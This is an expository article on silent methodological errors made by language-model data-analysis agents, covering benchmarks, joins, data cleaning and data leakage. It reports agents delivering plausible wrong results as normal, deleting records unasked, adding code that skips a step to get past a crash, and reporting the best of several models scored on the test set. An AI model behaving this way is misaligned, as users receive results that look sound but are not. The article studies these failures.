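# Silent methodological errors in data analyses by language-model agents

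## What a silent methodological error is

A silent methodological error is a fault in the method of a data analysis that raises no software error and leaves a plausible result. The code runs to the end, the table has the expected columns and the numbers are believable, yet the analysis does not support its conclusion. Human analysts have always made such errors, but researchers now study them in language models because these systems carry out whole analyses from a plain request. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) points out that the person who receives the answer is often a business user or compliance reviewer who cannot reconstruct the query behind it.

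A data-analysis agent is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the output and repeats until it delivers an analysis. Consumer products already include such agents. OpenAI's help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT* says the chatbot can write and run Python in a notebook on files the user uploads. The page advises users to review the code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result, and warns that ChatGPT may choose a method that does not match their intent.

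### How a data-analysis agent works

*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a run as a sequence (a₁, o₁, D₁), …, (aₙ, oₙ, Dₙ) that ends in a finished product such as a report or a trained model. Here a is an action, usually a piece of code; o is the observation it returns, such as a printed summary or an error message; and D is the state of the data after the action. The observation gives only a partial view of the data. If an agent joins two tables, loses a third of the rows and then prints the first five, those five rows look normal and don't show the loss.

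*DS-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of the same name. The user supplies a question and a folder of files. For each file, a model call writes a short script that loads it and prints its structure, such as column names and data types. A planner proposes a first step, a coder turns the plan into a script, and the computer runs it. Another model call, the verifier, receives the question, plan, code and output, and returns a verdict of "sufficient" or "insufficient". If the verdict is "insufficient", a router either adds a step or identifies an earlier step as faulty. In the second case, DS-STAR removes that step and everything after it, then plans again from there. The loop stops when the verifier accepts the plan or the permitted rounds run out. For open-ended requests, an extended version splits the request into smaller questions, answers each with the same loop and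 writes a report that cites those answers as evidence.

DS-STAR also has a debugger, which starts from the traceback, the message Python prints when a script fails. A script that joins two tables on the wrong column can run without a traceback, so the debugger never starts. Only the verifier could then catch the error, and it is a language model with no correct answer to compare against. Nam and colleagues added the verifier because an earlier system checked correctness only by whether the code ran successfully.

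### Four outcomes of a run

The most obvious problem is a crash, as when a script refers to a column that does not exist and Python stops with an error. Agents repair many crashes themselves. A visible failure is a run that ends without an answer, whether or not any code crashed. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports a test on 54 published papers in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks. This wastes time, but the user knows that the work is not done.

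A wrong answer delivered as normal gives no such notice. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without a pairing condition, which paired every row of one with every row of the other, and delivered a tidy table of 25 rows. Such errors can be much harder to spot. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), which tested language models on preparing survey data, the weakest model's scripts ran without warnings and its variables looked well formed. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with a correct dataset exposed the errors. Yan and colleagues also examined 580 failed runs of DS-STAR, all with a score of zero, from three benchmarks. They found that 405 of these failed runs, about 70%, had delivered normal-looking wrong results.

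The remaining outcome is a right answer reached by an invalid method. A query may omit a filter that the question requires and still return the expected number, because the filter would have changed nothing in the current data. After the data are updated, the same query may return a wrong number. Dutta and Moharir looked for such cases in queries written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, for 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a benchmark for writing database queries. They checked each query's operations against those of a reference query. Under three ways of prompting, the model answered 20, 22 and 24 questions correctly, but 11, 13 and 11 of those answers, respectively, came from queries that failed the check. These counts probably overstate the problem because, as Dutta and Moharir acknowledge, the checker also flags a valid query written in another form when it cannot prove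 that the query is equivalent to the reference.

The term "silent methodological error" covers both the wrong answer delivered as normal and the right answer reached by an invalid method.

### Terms for judging a method

The *estimand* is the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. Dutta and Moharir give the example of an analyst who asks which region had the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. An agent could add up revenue instead of averaging it, leave the trial accounts in, or use the calendar quarter when the company means its fiscal quarter. With any of these errors, the agent would still name a region, but it would have estimated a different quantity from the one the analyst asked about.

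A *specification* is one complete set of choices about the sample, variables, model and standard errors (which measure how much an estimate would vary from one sample to the next). Changing any of these choices makes a new specification.

A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect and the test's assumptions held. A small p-value, by convention below 0.05, counts as evidence against "no effect". It is not the probability that the hypothesis is false. A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, again if the assumptions hold. In the BIRD experiment, there were 11 failed checks among 20 correct answers, a rate of 55%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 31.5% to 76.9%, because there were only 20 cases.

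Statistical software computes both quantities whether or not the assumptions hold. For example, a trial might give a drug to some of 50 patients and measure each patient's blood pressure twenty times. If the analysis treats the 1,000 readings as coming from 1,000 separate people, the software will usually report a p-value that is far too small, and it will give no warning.

An analyst fits a predictive model on a *training set*, chooses among candidate models and settings on a *validation set*, and measures the finished model on a *test set* that has not been used in any earlier work. *Data leakage* is the use, in building or choosing a model, of information that belongs to the test set or would be unavailable in real use. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a suite of checks for agents that build clinical prediction models, includes a rule about availability. A model may use a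 variable only if its value is known by the moment of prediction, and a variable computed from others is allowed only if all of them are. Length of stay, for instance, can help predict death in hospital, but it is unknown at admission. Using such a variable raises the score on the test set as well as the validation set, because the test records contain the same column, so a high test score does not rule out such a leak.

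### Errors and defensible differences

Two competent analysts can reach different results from the same data without either making an error. A data task rarely has one canonical solution, as Zhou and colleagues note, and published studies seldom record every choice. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from an article on immigration and support for social policy. The article and its supplement did not document four decisions about the sample, including how to sort education codes from two survey waves into three categories and how to treat self-employment for people outside the labour force. The agents had to guess, and their choices, though defensible, changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents per outcome.

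Another of the four decisions is how to handle the value 999,996, which the 1996 survey uses in its household-income column to mean "no answer". An analyst can defend either dropping those respondents or estimating their incomes from other information. Leaving the code in place is not defensible, because the analysis then treats people who declined to answer as having incomes of nearly a million.

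A specification is invalid if it violates the study design, ignores the structure of the data or answers a different question from the one asked. Tuning a model on the test set violates the design, because those records were reserved for the final measurement. Merging two rankings without a key ignores the structure of the data, and so does counting repeated readings as separate people. Reporting a total when the user asked for an average answers a different question. A specification that avoids all three problems is defensible, even if its result is unwelcome or unusual. Wide disagreement between results is therefore weak evidence of error. In one many-analyst study, 73 teams tested the same hypothesis on the same data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

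Some cases are borderline. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a cancer dataset and asked whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with the tumour's purity. The agent identified a few extreme points, ran a linear regression anyway and reported a highly significant association. A Spearman test, which uses only the rank order of the values, found no association. Miao and colleagues class the regression as an error. The agent's choice could be defended on the grounds that the two methods estimate different quantities, the slope of a straight line and the strength of a rank correlation, and that the question did not specify either. This defence would be more convincing if the agent had reported the result with and without the extreme points. But a handful of tumours produced the association, and the agent had noticed the extreme points before it drew its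 conclusion.

### How studies establish that an error occurred

A silent error produces no error message, so researchers need a standard to check the analysis against. Studies use a reference analysis, simulated data with a known truth, a planted trap or an expert audit of the code, and often combine them. How to interpret an error rate depends on what each method can miss.

A reference analysis is a checked analysis of the same data, usually by human experts. Miao and colleagues built P-Bench, a set of 425 hypothesis-testing tasks, by running the reference code for each task, taking the correct p-value from the log, and having reviewers trained in statistics check every task. But references also contain errors. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found faulty questions or reference queries in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev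 and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow tasks with public answers. One reference query swapped longitude and latitude, and another counted kindergarten pupils among grades 1 to 12. Dutta and Moharir used BIRD Mini-Dev as their standard for both answers and operations, so some of the mismatches they counted may come from errors in the benchmark. Published articles can also be wrong. Alizadeh and colleagues traced one persistent mismatch to a misprint in the original table, which no correct reproduction could match.

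Comparing an analysis with a reference can also make a defensible difference look like an error. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, the best model coded ethnicity using the category labels from earlier survey rounds, while the reference used the more general labels from later rounds. Regressions on the two datasets still gave identical coefficients. Comparing only final answers also cannot detect a right answer reached by an invalid method.

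Researchers who simulate data write the process that generates the records, so they know the truth in advance. Bao and colleagues simulated hospital admissions in which procedures, later complications and length of stay depend on whether the patient dies, so any admission-time model that uses those columns has leakage. Simulation can also separate a bad method from bad luck. A valid test at the 0.05 level will report an effect in about 5% of datasets that contain none, so one false positive is weak evidence against a method, but a rate of 30% over thousands of such simulated datasets shows that the method is invalid. Simulated records contain only the difficulties that their designer wrote into them. Knowing how the data were generated also does not always settle the right answer. For the 8,642 simulated tasks that Miao and colleagues made to train their own agent, the answer key is the output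 of one chosen method on the simulated data, so the answers depend on that choice.

A researcher plants a trap by putting a known hazard into an otherwise ordinary task. P-Bench contains outliers and clustered observations that mislead a naive test, and LeakBench gives the agent access to columns of data from after admission. The result is easy to interpret because the agent either used the forbidden column or did not. But a trap detects only the error it was built for, and an agent that avoids it may make other errors in the same script. The researcher also decides how often the hazard appears, so the rate at which agents fall for it does not estimate the rate in everyday work. The label "forbidden" can itself be questionable. For the real hospital records in LeakBench, Bao and colleagues used the timing of each field to decide what counts as available, and clinical experts have not yet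 independently validated those decisions.

In an expert audit, qualified people read the code and the trace, the full record of the agent's steps. This is the most open-ended of these approaches because it can turn up errors that nobody anticipated, but readers overlook things. An earlier expert audit of BIRD Mini-Dev put the benchmark's error rate at 32.3%. Jin and colleagues put it at 52.8%, using an AI reviewer to point out suspect items and leaving the decisions to human experts. Stricter criteria may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

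An audit's results also depend on which runs the auditors examine. Yan and colleagues examined only runs that scored zero, so their count could not include right answers reached by an invalid method. They also give no figure for how well independent raters would agree on the categories. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which catalogues silent failures in a working agent system outside data analysis, acknowledges that it includes only failures somebody has noticed and explained, so it misses those that are still silent.

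## Errors in preparing data

Before an agent fits any model, it turns raw files into one table. It finds the right files and columns, joins tables, decides which records to include, handles missing values and recodes variables. The software stops only when an operation is impossible, because it cannot check whether an operation suits the question.

### Finding files and columns

An agent usually judges a file by its name, column headings and a few printed rows, so it can misread how the file stores its data. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (Chen and Arifuzzaman, 2026) describes a request for monthly returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The membership file has one row per date, with the companies' ticker symbols in one comma-separated string. A model that assumed a more common layout kept rewriting its code until it ran out of attempts and delivered nothing.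 If it had taken only the first ticker in each row, it would have delivered a normal-looking table that tracked one stock.

### Joining tables

A join combines two tables by matching the values of a shared column, called the key. Suppose three patients have costs of 100, 200 and 300, and an agent joins them to a table of visits in which the third patient appears twice:

| Patient | Cost | Visit |
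|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 March |
| 2 | 200 | 5 March |
| 3 | 300 | 8 March |
| 3 | 300 | 20 March |

The true mean cost is (100 + 200 + 300) / 3 = 200. The joined table gives (100 + 200 + 300 + 300) / 4 = 225. In general, if patient i has cost cᵢ and nᵢ visits, the mean after the join is Σnᵢcᵢ / Σnᵢ, so each patient counts once per visit. Patients who visit more often tend to cost more, so this mean is usually too high. The standard error also falls, from about 58 to 48, because the software treats the four rows as four independent patients.

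Comparing row counts would catch this mistake, since three rows became four, but would miss it if the first patient had no visits. The default join in pandas, the usual Python library for tables, drops records without a match. The joined table would then have the expected three rows, with costs of 200, 300 and 300 and a mean of about 267. Counting distinct patients before and after the join is safer. The pandas join function can also stop with an error when a key repeats, but only if the agent turns that option on.

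An agent can merge two files on the wrong column. *DataSciBench* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of data-science tasks, reports that a model asked to merge two files may invent a common column without looking at the real ones. If neither file contains that column, the code normally crashes. The error is silent when both files contain the column but it means different things in each. For example, if "id" numbers patients in one file and visits in the other, the merge pairs patient 7 with visit 7.

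### Deciding whom to include

An agent can get a filter wrong by a single character. Writing "age > 65" when the criterion is 65 or older excludes everyone who is exactly 65, and language models have made this strict-inequality error on clinical data. An agent can also choose the wrong population. If it applies today's list of S&P 500 members to past years, it leaves out companies that failed or shrank, and past returns look better than they were. This survivorship bias is one of the hazards in Chen and Arifuzzaman's tasks.

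Agents also remove records without being asked. Zhang and colleagues print a script that o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote when asked for a bar chart of group means. Before calculating anything, the script deleted every row with a blank in any column, every duplicate row and every value far from the middle half of the data. In sales data, these steps would exclude a sale from average revenue because of a blank phone number, and would count two identical sales as one. The failure was visible in this run because the script never drew the chart. If it had drawn the chart after the same deletions, the means would have been for a different set of records.

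### Missing and impossible values

*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents deal correctly with such faults. Data-science experts supplied clean tables and questions, such as the average taxi fare per mile. Programs then added one kind of fault to at most 10% of the rows, positioned so that a naive calculation would fail or give a wrong answer. The models could run Python and were instructed to watch for all five kinds of fault. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for three of the nine models.

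| Fault in the table | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 84.9 | 98.1 |
| Missing entries | 50.9 | 73.6 | 37.7 |
| Placeholders and obvious errors | 54.7 | 54.7 | 41.5 |
| Outliers | 83.3 | 64.6 | 60.4 |
| Inconsistent formats | 79.2 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| Contradictions between cells | 41.1 | 44.6 | 30.4 |

Contradictions, such as a journey that ends before it starts, were the hardest for all three because no single cell looks wrong. Accuracy also depended on which repair was needed. o4-mini answered 67.6% of the tasks correctly when it should have dropped the affected rows, but only 44.8% when it had to work out the value from other cells, such as a missing body-mass index from height and weight. Gu and colleagues found that agents often ran a generic routine, such as dropping all incomplete rows, without identifying the problem.

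These figures may overstate the error rate somewhat, because the benchmark counts only one correction per task as right and an analyst could sometimes defend another. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Recoding variables

Recoding a variable means replacing its values, for example by merging categories, converting units or reading text as dates. A faulty recode often produces values that look valid on their own. For instance, spreadsheet programs can turn the page range "70-6" into the date "Jun-70".

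In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found corrupted dates in the supposedly clean reference version of Rayyan, a public table of biomedical articles that researchers use to test cleaning systems. For example, 1/1/13 had become 1/13/01, and all 722 date differences between the "dirty" and reference versions followed the same pattern. Yang and colleagues matched 44 sampled dates to records in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The year was right in 42 of the dirty values and in only one of the reference values. TabClean, a system that writes cleaning programs, earned credit for 461 repairs on this table, 434 of which reproduced the date error.

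### Faults spread across many rows

An agent can spot a negative age by looking at one cell, but a fault that shifts many plausible values together is harder to spot. In *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025) tested agents on both kinds of error in three public datasets: Titanic passengers, meat consumption by country and hotel bookings. They put three systematic errors into each training table and left the test data clean. The agents used GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in versions from 2024 and January 2025. Each agent could run Python and submit repaired tables. A fixed program trained a classifier on each submission and returned the classifier's score on the test data.

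No agent matched the score of a classifier trained on the original clean table. The agents corrected some faults that were visible within a row. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed implausibly high fish consumption in landlocked countries such as Afghanistan and Nepal, but it then multiplied the values by an arbitrary factor of 0.3. In the hotel table, Bendinelli and colleagues had added 10 days to every lead time (the interval between booking and arrival) in 2016, and no model found this shift. They had also blanked 70% of the entries for Portugal in later years. Portugal was the most common country in the 2015 records, but the agents used this information in only one run. In the other runs, they typically filled the gaps with "Other".

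The agents probably missed this error because they rarely compared groups of rows. In the traces, they printed the first rows, a summary of each column and counts of negative or missing values. If 40% of the bookings were from 2016, the added days would raise the overall mean by only four, and no single value would look impossible. Mean lead times by year would show the jump, but an analyst would still need some reason to call it an error, because guests might really have started booking earlier.

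The hotel table was hard for people too, and two data scientists who had an hour for each table achieved no improvement on it. When Gemini could use 2 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) instead of 200,000, its gain on the hotel data rose from 0.08% to 1.90%. Some of that gain may come from trial and error, since every submission was scored on the same test data and only the best one counted.

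Fadlallah (2026), in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, planted errors in financial, clinical and environmental tables and compared ordinary data-profiling code with several agent set-ups built on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The profiling code had an F1 score of 0.561, and the best agent set-up scored 0.421. An F1 score is high only if a method finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. The best agent set-up damaged no valid data, but it made no direct repairs. A stronger model might well reverse the ranking, but *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that cleaning agents lack effective safeguards against accumulated errors and invented repairs.

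### Remembered columns and facts

Well-known public datasets can also lead a model into error, because its training data may include them. Zhang and colleagues describe a task that used the penguin dataset without some of its usual columns. GPT-4o still wrote code to process the missing columns, probably because many tutorials handle them in the same way, and the dataset's name makes the model likely to generate that code whatever the file contains.

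Code that reads a missing column normally crashes. The error becomes silent if the script checks for the column and skips the step when it is missing, or if the script assigns values to the column and so creates it. An agent may add such a check to get past a crash. Zhang and colleagues observed this while building their benchmark but do not report how often it happens.

A model can also overwrite values in a file with facts it remembers. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving famous films a false director in both the input and the reference, for example Stanley Kubrick for *Taken*, which Pierre Morel directed. They asked models to clean the table and leave correct cells alone. Of 57 false directors, DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced 39 with the real one, GPT-6.1-Sol 53, Qwen3.8-Max 56 and GLM-5.3 all 57. This is an error when the table is supposed to take priority, as with fictional, anonymised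 or deliberately altered data, though most people would welcome the correction in an ordinary film database. When told in the prompt that the table took priority over real-world knowledge, DeepSeek replaced 12, GPT none, Qwen 23 and GLM 10. The models rarely overwrote the cities of hospitals and breweries. These tests used single prompts with 20 rows each, so an agent that cleans a table through code may behave differently.

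None of this requires a model to have memorised whole rows. Yang and colleagues gave several models ten consecutive rows from public cleaning benchmarks and asked for the next one. Excluding values that a model could predict from patterns in the table, the best accuracy was 8.5%, and they found no positive evidence that the models remembered rows. The test did not cover the penguin data, and they cite earlier work that found strong memorisation of two other classic datasets, Iris and Wine. For a third, Adult, that work found signs of memorisation mostly in the column headings and first rows. Remembering the headings would be enough to explain the penguin case.

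A model's familiarity with public data can also make its test scores misleading. In one table of films, some years appeared as three-year ranges, and the middle year was usually correct. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 91% of these entries when the table used real names, but 18% when Yang and colleagues replaced the names with invented ones and left the ranges unchanged. A good result on a famous public table is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform well on a company's private data.

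### Asking agents about hazards

An agent may miss a hazard because it cannot recognise it or because it was not told to look for it. Chen and Arifuzzaman tried to separate these explanations with DiscRun-Bench, which has 33 task variants built on ten groups of data, including river flows, business loans and retail sales. Some variants name a hazard in the prompt, while others leave the agent to discover it. The benchmark scores the correctness of the data separately from whether the agent warns the user about problems such as incomplete coverage or disagreement between sources.

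They tested two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On the variants with a hint, Sonnet passed 70%, Haiku 57%, GPT-4o-mini 9% and Gemini 0%. The two weakest models mostly failed visibly, without giving a valid answer. The Claude models' results depended heavily on the type of hazard. Sonnet missed none of 19 unit-conversion hazards and Haiku missed one. But when a file's format differed from its documentation, Sonnet failed to mention the discrepancy in 18 of 19 cases and Haiku in all 18.

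Chen and Arifuzzaman then put Haiku 4.5 into a four-stage procedure called PRVR, for Plan, Run, Verify and Resolve:

1. In the Plan stage, the model reads the request and lists the goals, the likely input files and the topics that the answer should cover.
2. In the Run stage, the ordinary agent does the work with this plan in its instructions, but may depart from it if the data contradict it.
3. In the Verify stage, a model call reviews the submitted answer, and a fixed program checks the format of the files.
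4. In the Resolve stage, the system sends corrections back for another attempt or refers the task to a person.

With PRVR, the share of relevant hazards that Haiku reported rose from 74% to 90% overall and from 57% to 74% on variants without a hint. Haiku's mean task score rose from 0.71 to 0.90, above the 0.82 that Sonnet 4.6 reached without PRVR. Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that silent failure in data preparation is "substantially an elicitation problem", meaning that the model could often have given the warning if its procedure had required it. PRVR uses the same model and adds no task-specific knowledge, which supports this reading.

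However, the score gain is weaker evidence than it looks. In the paper's breakdown, better planning accounts for 57% of the gain and more tolerant reading of the submitted answers for 48%. Retries add 6%, and tasks whose scores fell subtract 10%. In 22 of 147 ordinary runs, Haiku wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting, which the original scorer rejected. Accepting such answers is unrelated to noticing hazards. The rise in reported hazards is more direct evidence, but how much of it also came from formatting cannot be determined from the saved outputs. The scorer also relies on keywords, so it may give an agent credit for mentioning a hazard it has not understood.

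The elicitation claim is therefore plausible for Haiku 4.5, though the model still missed about a quarter of the hazards that the prompt did not name. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not improve under PRVR. GPT-4o-mini filled its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, before it reached a clean answer, and Flash-Lite could not use the plan well.

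## Data splits and leakage

An agent that builds a predictive model divides the rows of its table into training, validation and test sets. Data leakage usually makes the test score too high, and the software raises no error. Human researchers also make this mistake. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) cites an ongoing survey that had found leakage in 648 published papers from 30 fields by mid-2024.

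### Leakage routes

| Route | Example | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing before the split | An agent rescales incomes with the mean of all rows, including the test rows. | Split first, then compute the mean from the training rows. |
| The same person on both sides | A patient's first admission is in the training set and her second is in the test set. | Keep all of a person's rows in one set. |
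| Shuffled time series | An agent trains a model on Monday's and Wednesday's prices and tests it on Tuesday's. | Train on earlier dates and test on later ones. |
| Variables from after the moment of prediction | A model that predicts death at admission uses the length of stay. | Exclude every variable whose value is unknown at that moment. |
| Repeated tuning on the test set | An agent scores 20 models on the test set and reports the best. | Choose on the validation set and use the test set once. |

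Some of these leaks are visible in the code. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong et al., 2025) describes a tool that searches notebooks for three patterns: training on rows that include test data, preprocessing before the split, and repeated scoring on the same test rows. The tool repairs the second pattern by moving the split before the preprocessing. Other leaks depend on facts that code alone does not show, such as whether two rows belong to the same patient or when a hospital recorded a field, so finding them requires knowledge of the data.

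Repeated tuning on the test set takes only a few lines of code. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) includes a short script that fits a logistic regression and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and prints the test score of each. An analyst who then reports the better model has used the test set as a validation set. Roth's library raises an error when a script tries to assess a second model on the same test set, though only within one session. Roth also claims that language models write such scripts because most of their training examples follow this pattern, which is plausible, but the paper does not measure how often they do so. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo et al., 2025) tested for this behaviour by adding label errors that cap the accuracy a system can reach without tuning on the test set.

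### Choosing features from pure noise

The textbook case of leakage involves cross-validation, which divides the data into several parts, or folds. The analyst trains a model on all folds but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until every fold has been the test data once. *K-fold cross-validation*, a set of Stanford course notes, describes an analyst who wants to classify 200 people by whether they have cancer, using 1,000 measurements of gene expression. The analyst picks the 20 most significant genes from all 200 people and only then starts cross-validation, which the notes call the wrong way to do it.

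*Common pitfalls*, in the manual of the widely used Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives an example of the effect. A script generates 200 rows, each with 10,000 columns of random numbers and a random yes-or-no label. No column has any relation to the label, so a model should be right about half the time. The script keeps the 25 columns most strongly associated with the label across all 200 rows, then splits the data and trains a classifier, which has a test accuracy of 0.76. When the script splits first and selects columns using only the training rows, the accuracy is 0.5.

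The difference comes from chance correlations. With 200 rows, the correlation between a random column and the label typically differs from zero by about 1/√200, or 0.07. The strongest 25 of 10,000 such columns each have a correlation of at least about 0.21, positive or negative. Because the test set is 50 of the same 200 rows used to select these columns, the chance correlations tend to appear there too. If the script selects columns using only the 150 training rows, the chosen columns still correlate with the label in those rows, but on average they have no correlation with it in the test rows.

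Cross-validation doesn't prevent leakage if the columns are selected first, because the rows in every fold have already influenced the selection. The analyst has to repeat the selection in each round, using only that round's training rows. When scikit-learn does this on the random data, the mean accuracy is 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between folds. Selecting columns first has misled researchers with real data too. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a textbook section, describes gene studies with fewer than 100 samples and thousands of predictors, in which cross-validation gave error rates close to zero, but error rates on separate samples were 15 to 20% higher. In one of these datasets, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) could still get an error rate of zero after scrambling the labels.

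### How much each route inflates the score

Most studies of leakage measure it by the change in AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a model that predicts death, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared leaky and clean versions of the same analysis on six public and two simulated datasets, with three kinds of model. Roth made the same comparison on up to 2,047 public datasets. The table shows the average rise in AUROC from leakage.

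| Leak | Sharma | Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling before the split | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Filling gaps with the overall median | −0.001 | – |
| Choosing features before the split | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Target encoding before the split | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Copies of test rows in the training set | 0.015 | 0.004 to 0.024 |
| Best of 10 models on the test set | – | 0.040 |
| Shuffled time series | – | 0.023 |

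Roth's range for copied rows in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* covers six kinds of model. Models that can memorise single rows gain the most from copied rows. In Sharma's tests, random forests gained 0.026 and logistic regression gained 0.007. Both figures for feature selection come from data with many columns relative to the number of rows. Sharma added at least 150 columns of noise to each dataset, and Roth's figure covers only 49 datasets.

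Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the rows in it. If the average includes test rows, and a postcode has two rows with one in the test set, that row's own outcome makes up half of the average. Sharma added a meaningless categorical variable to each dataset. AUROC for logistic regression rose by 0.059 with about two rows per category and by 0.006 with fifty.

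Scaling and filling in missing values do not use the outcome, so they leak much less than steps that do. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, allows screening columns before cross-validation if the screening ignores the outcome. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) disputes this exemption because such steps can also bias the result. The near-zero averages show that the bias is small for common steps on ordinary tables, but neither Sharma nor Roth claims that it is always small. Splitting the data first takes no extra work, so the exemption has little practical value.

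Picking the best of several models by their test scores inflates the reported score, even if all the models are equally good. Suppose ten models each have a true AUROC of 0.80, and their test scores vary around it with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will average about 0.80 + 1.54 × 0.02 = 0.83. In practice the inflation is smaller, because the scores of models tested on the same rows tend to be too high or too low together.

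Roth's figure of 0.040 probably includes some real improvement as well as luck, because the leaky version picks the best of ten configurations, the clean version picks one at random, and some configurations are better than others. Roth attributes about 90% of the gain at typical dataset sizes to luck, which seems too high. Luck should shrink by about two thirds when the data grow from 1,000 to 10,000 rows, but the measured gain fell only from 0.048 to 0.039. This comparison is rough because the two sizes cover different datasets. Training the same random forest with ten random seeds and reporting the best result is a cleaner test, since the seeds differ only by luck. This raised AUROC by 0.016.

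Test scores can be inflated when rows about the same person appear in both the training and test sets. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes classifiers that detect a language model's false answers to questions about scientists, with several questions per scientist. One classifier's AUROC was 0.765 when all questions about a scientist were on the same side of the split, and 0.904 when questions were split at random. Another change in the procedure may explain part of the rise, and a different method's AUROC rose only from 0.908 to 0.917.

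### LeakBench

LeakBench (October 2026), an audit of clinical prediction agents by Bao and colleagues, studies variables from after the moment of prediction, which neither Sharma nor Roth measured. An agent builds a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital. The agent chooses the variables, model type and evaluation method, and a program called the verifier checks those choices.

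The verifier applies the availability rule by assigning each variable j an availability Aⱼ, which is 1 if tⱼ ≤ t and 0 otherwise, where tⱼ is the time the variable's value becomes known and t is the prediction time. A variable computed from others gets the lowest availability among its sources. If the agent does not declare the sources, the verifier treats the variable as unavailable. It then refits the same model without the unavailable variables, which shows how much of the score came from leakage.

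Bao and colleagues use three sets of data:

| Data | Admissions | Share who died | Prediction time | Forbidden variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hospitals | Generated by a program | About 8% | Admission | Later complications, procedures, length of stay |
| MIMIC-IV, real records from one centre | 430,731 | 2.0% | 24 hours after admission | Later laboratory results, procedures, length of stay |
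| MHFP, real records from 12 Chinese hospitals | 1.79 million | 0.52% | Admission | Diagnoses not present on admission, procedures, length of stay |

The experiments with different instructions use the simulated data. The MHFP data originally covered 14 hospitals, but Bao and colleagues applied a rule they had set in advance and excluded two with implausibly low mortality. Including those two did not change their conclusions.

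LeakBench also checks whether predicted risks match observed death rates, whether the agent reports results for each hospital, how it handles patients with unfamiliar diagnosis codes, and whether acting on the predictions would do better than treating everyone or no one. The verifier reports these checks separately, so a good result on them cannot make up for leakage.

### Why AUROC barely shows the leak

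On MIMIC-IV, the forbidden variables raised AUROC by only 0.07 but raised AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, by 0.38. Recall is the share of deaths that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged patients who die. As the analyst lowers the risk threshold for a flag, recall rises and precision usually falls. AUPRC is the average precision over all levels of recall. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the death rate, here 0.02.

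AUROC is also an average over all levels of recall, but of a different quantity: 1 minus the false-alarm rate, which is the share of survivors that the model flags. If a share π of patients die, a model with recall r and false-alarm rate f has

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When deaths are rare, π is small and survivors dominate the denominator, so a small change in f can change the precision greatly. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients die, and a clean model flags 100 of them along with 490 of the 9,800 survivors. Its false-alarm rate is 5% and its precision is 100/590, or 17%. If a leaked variable cuts the false alarms to 49, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.5% and the precision rises to 100/149, or 67%. At this recall, specificity, which AUROC averages, has risen by 4.5 percentage points, while precision, which AUPRC averages, has risen by 50.

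Leakage also can't raise AUROC much when the clean score is already high. In Sharma's tests, target encoding before the split barely changed AUROC on a wine dataset with a clean score of 0.997, but raised it by 0.098 on another dataset with a clean score of 0.703.

On the simulated data, leaky models had an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.86, which is believable for a mortality model, so a user who looks only at AUROC is unlikely to suspect leakage. The gap between leaky and clean models is larger in AUPRC, but a user can see it only by also fitting a clean model.

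### Four instructions, ten runs each

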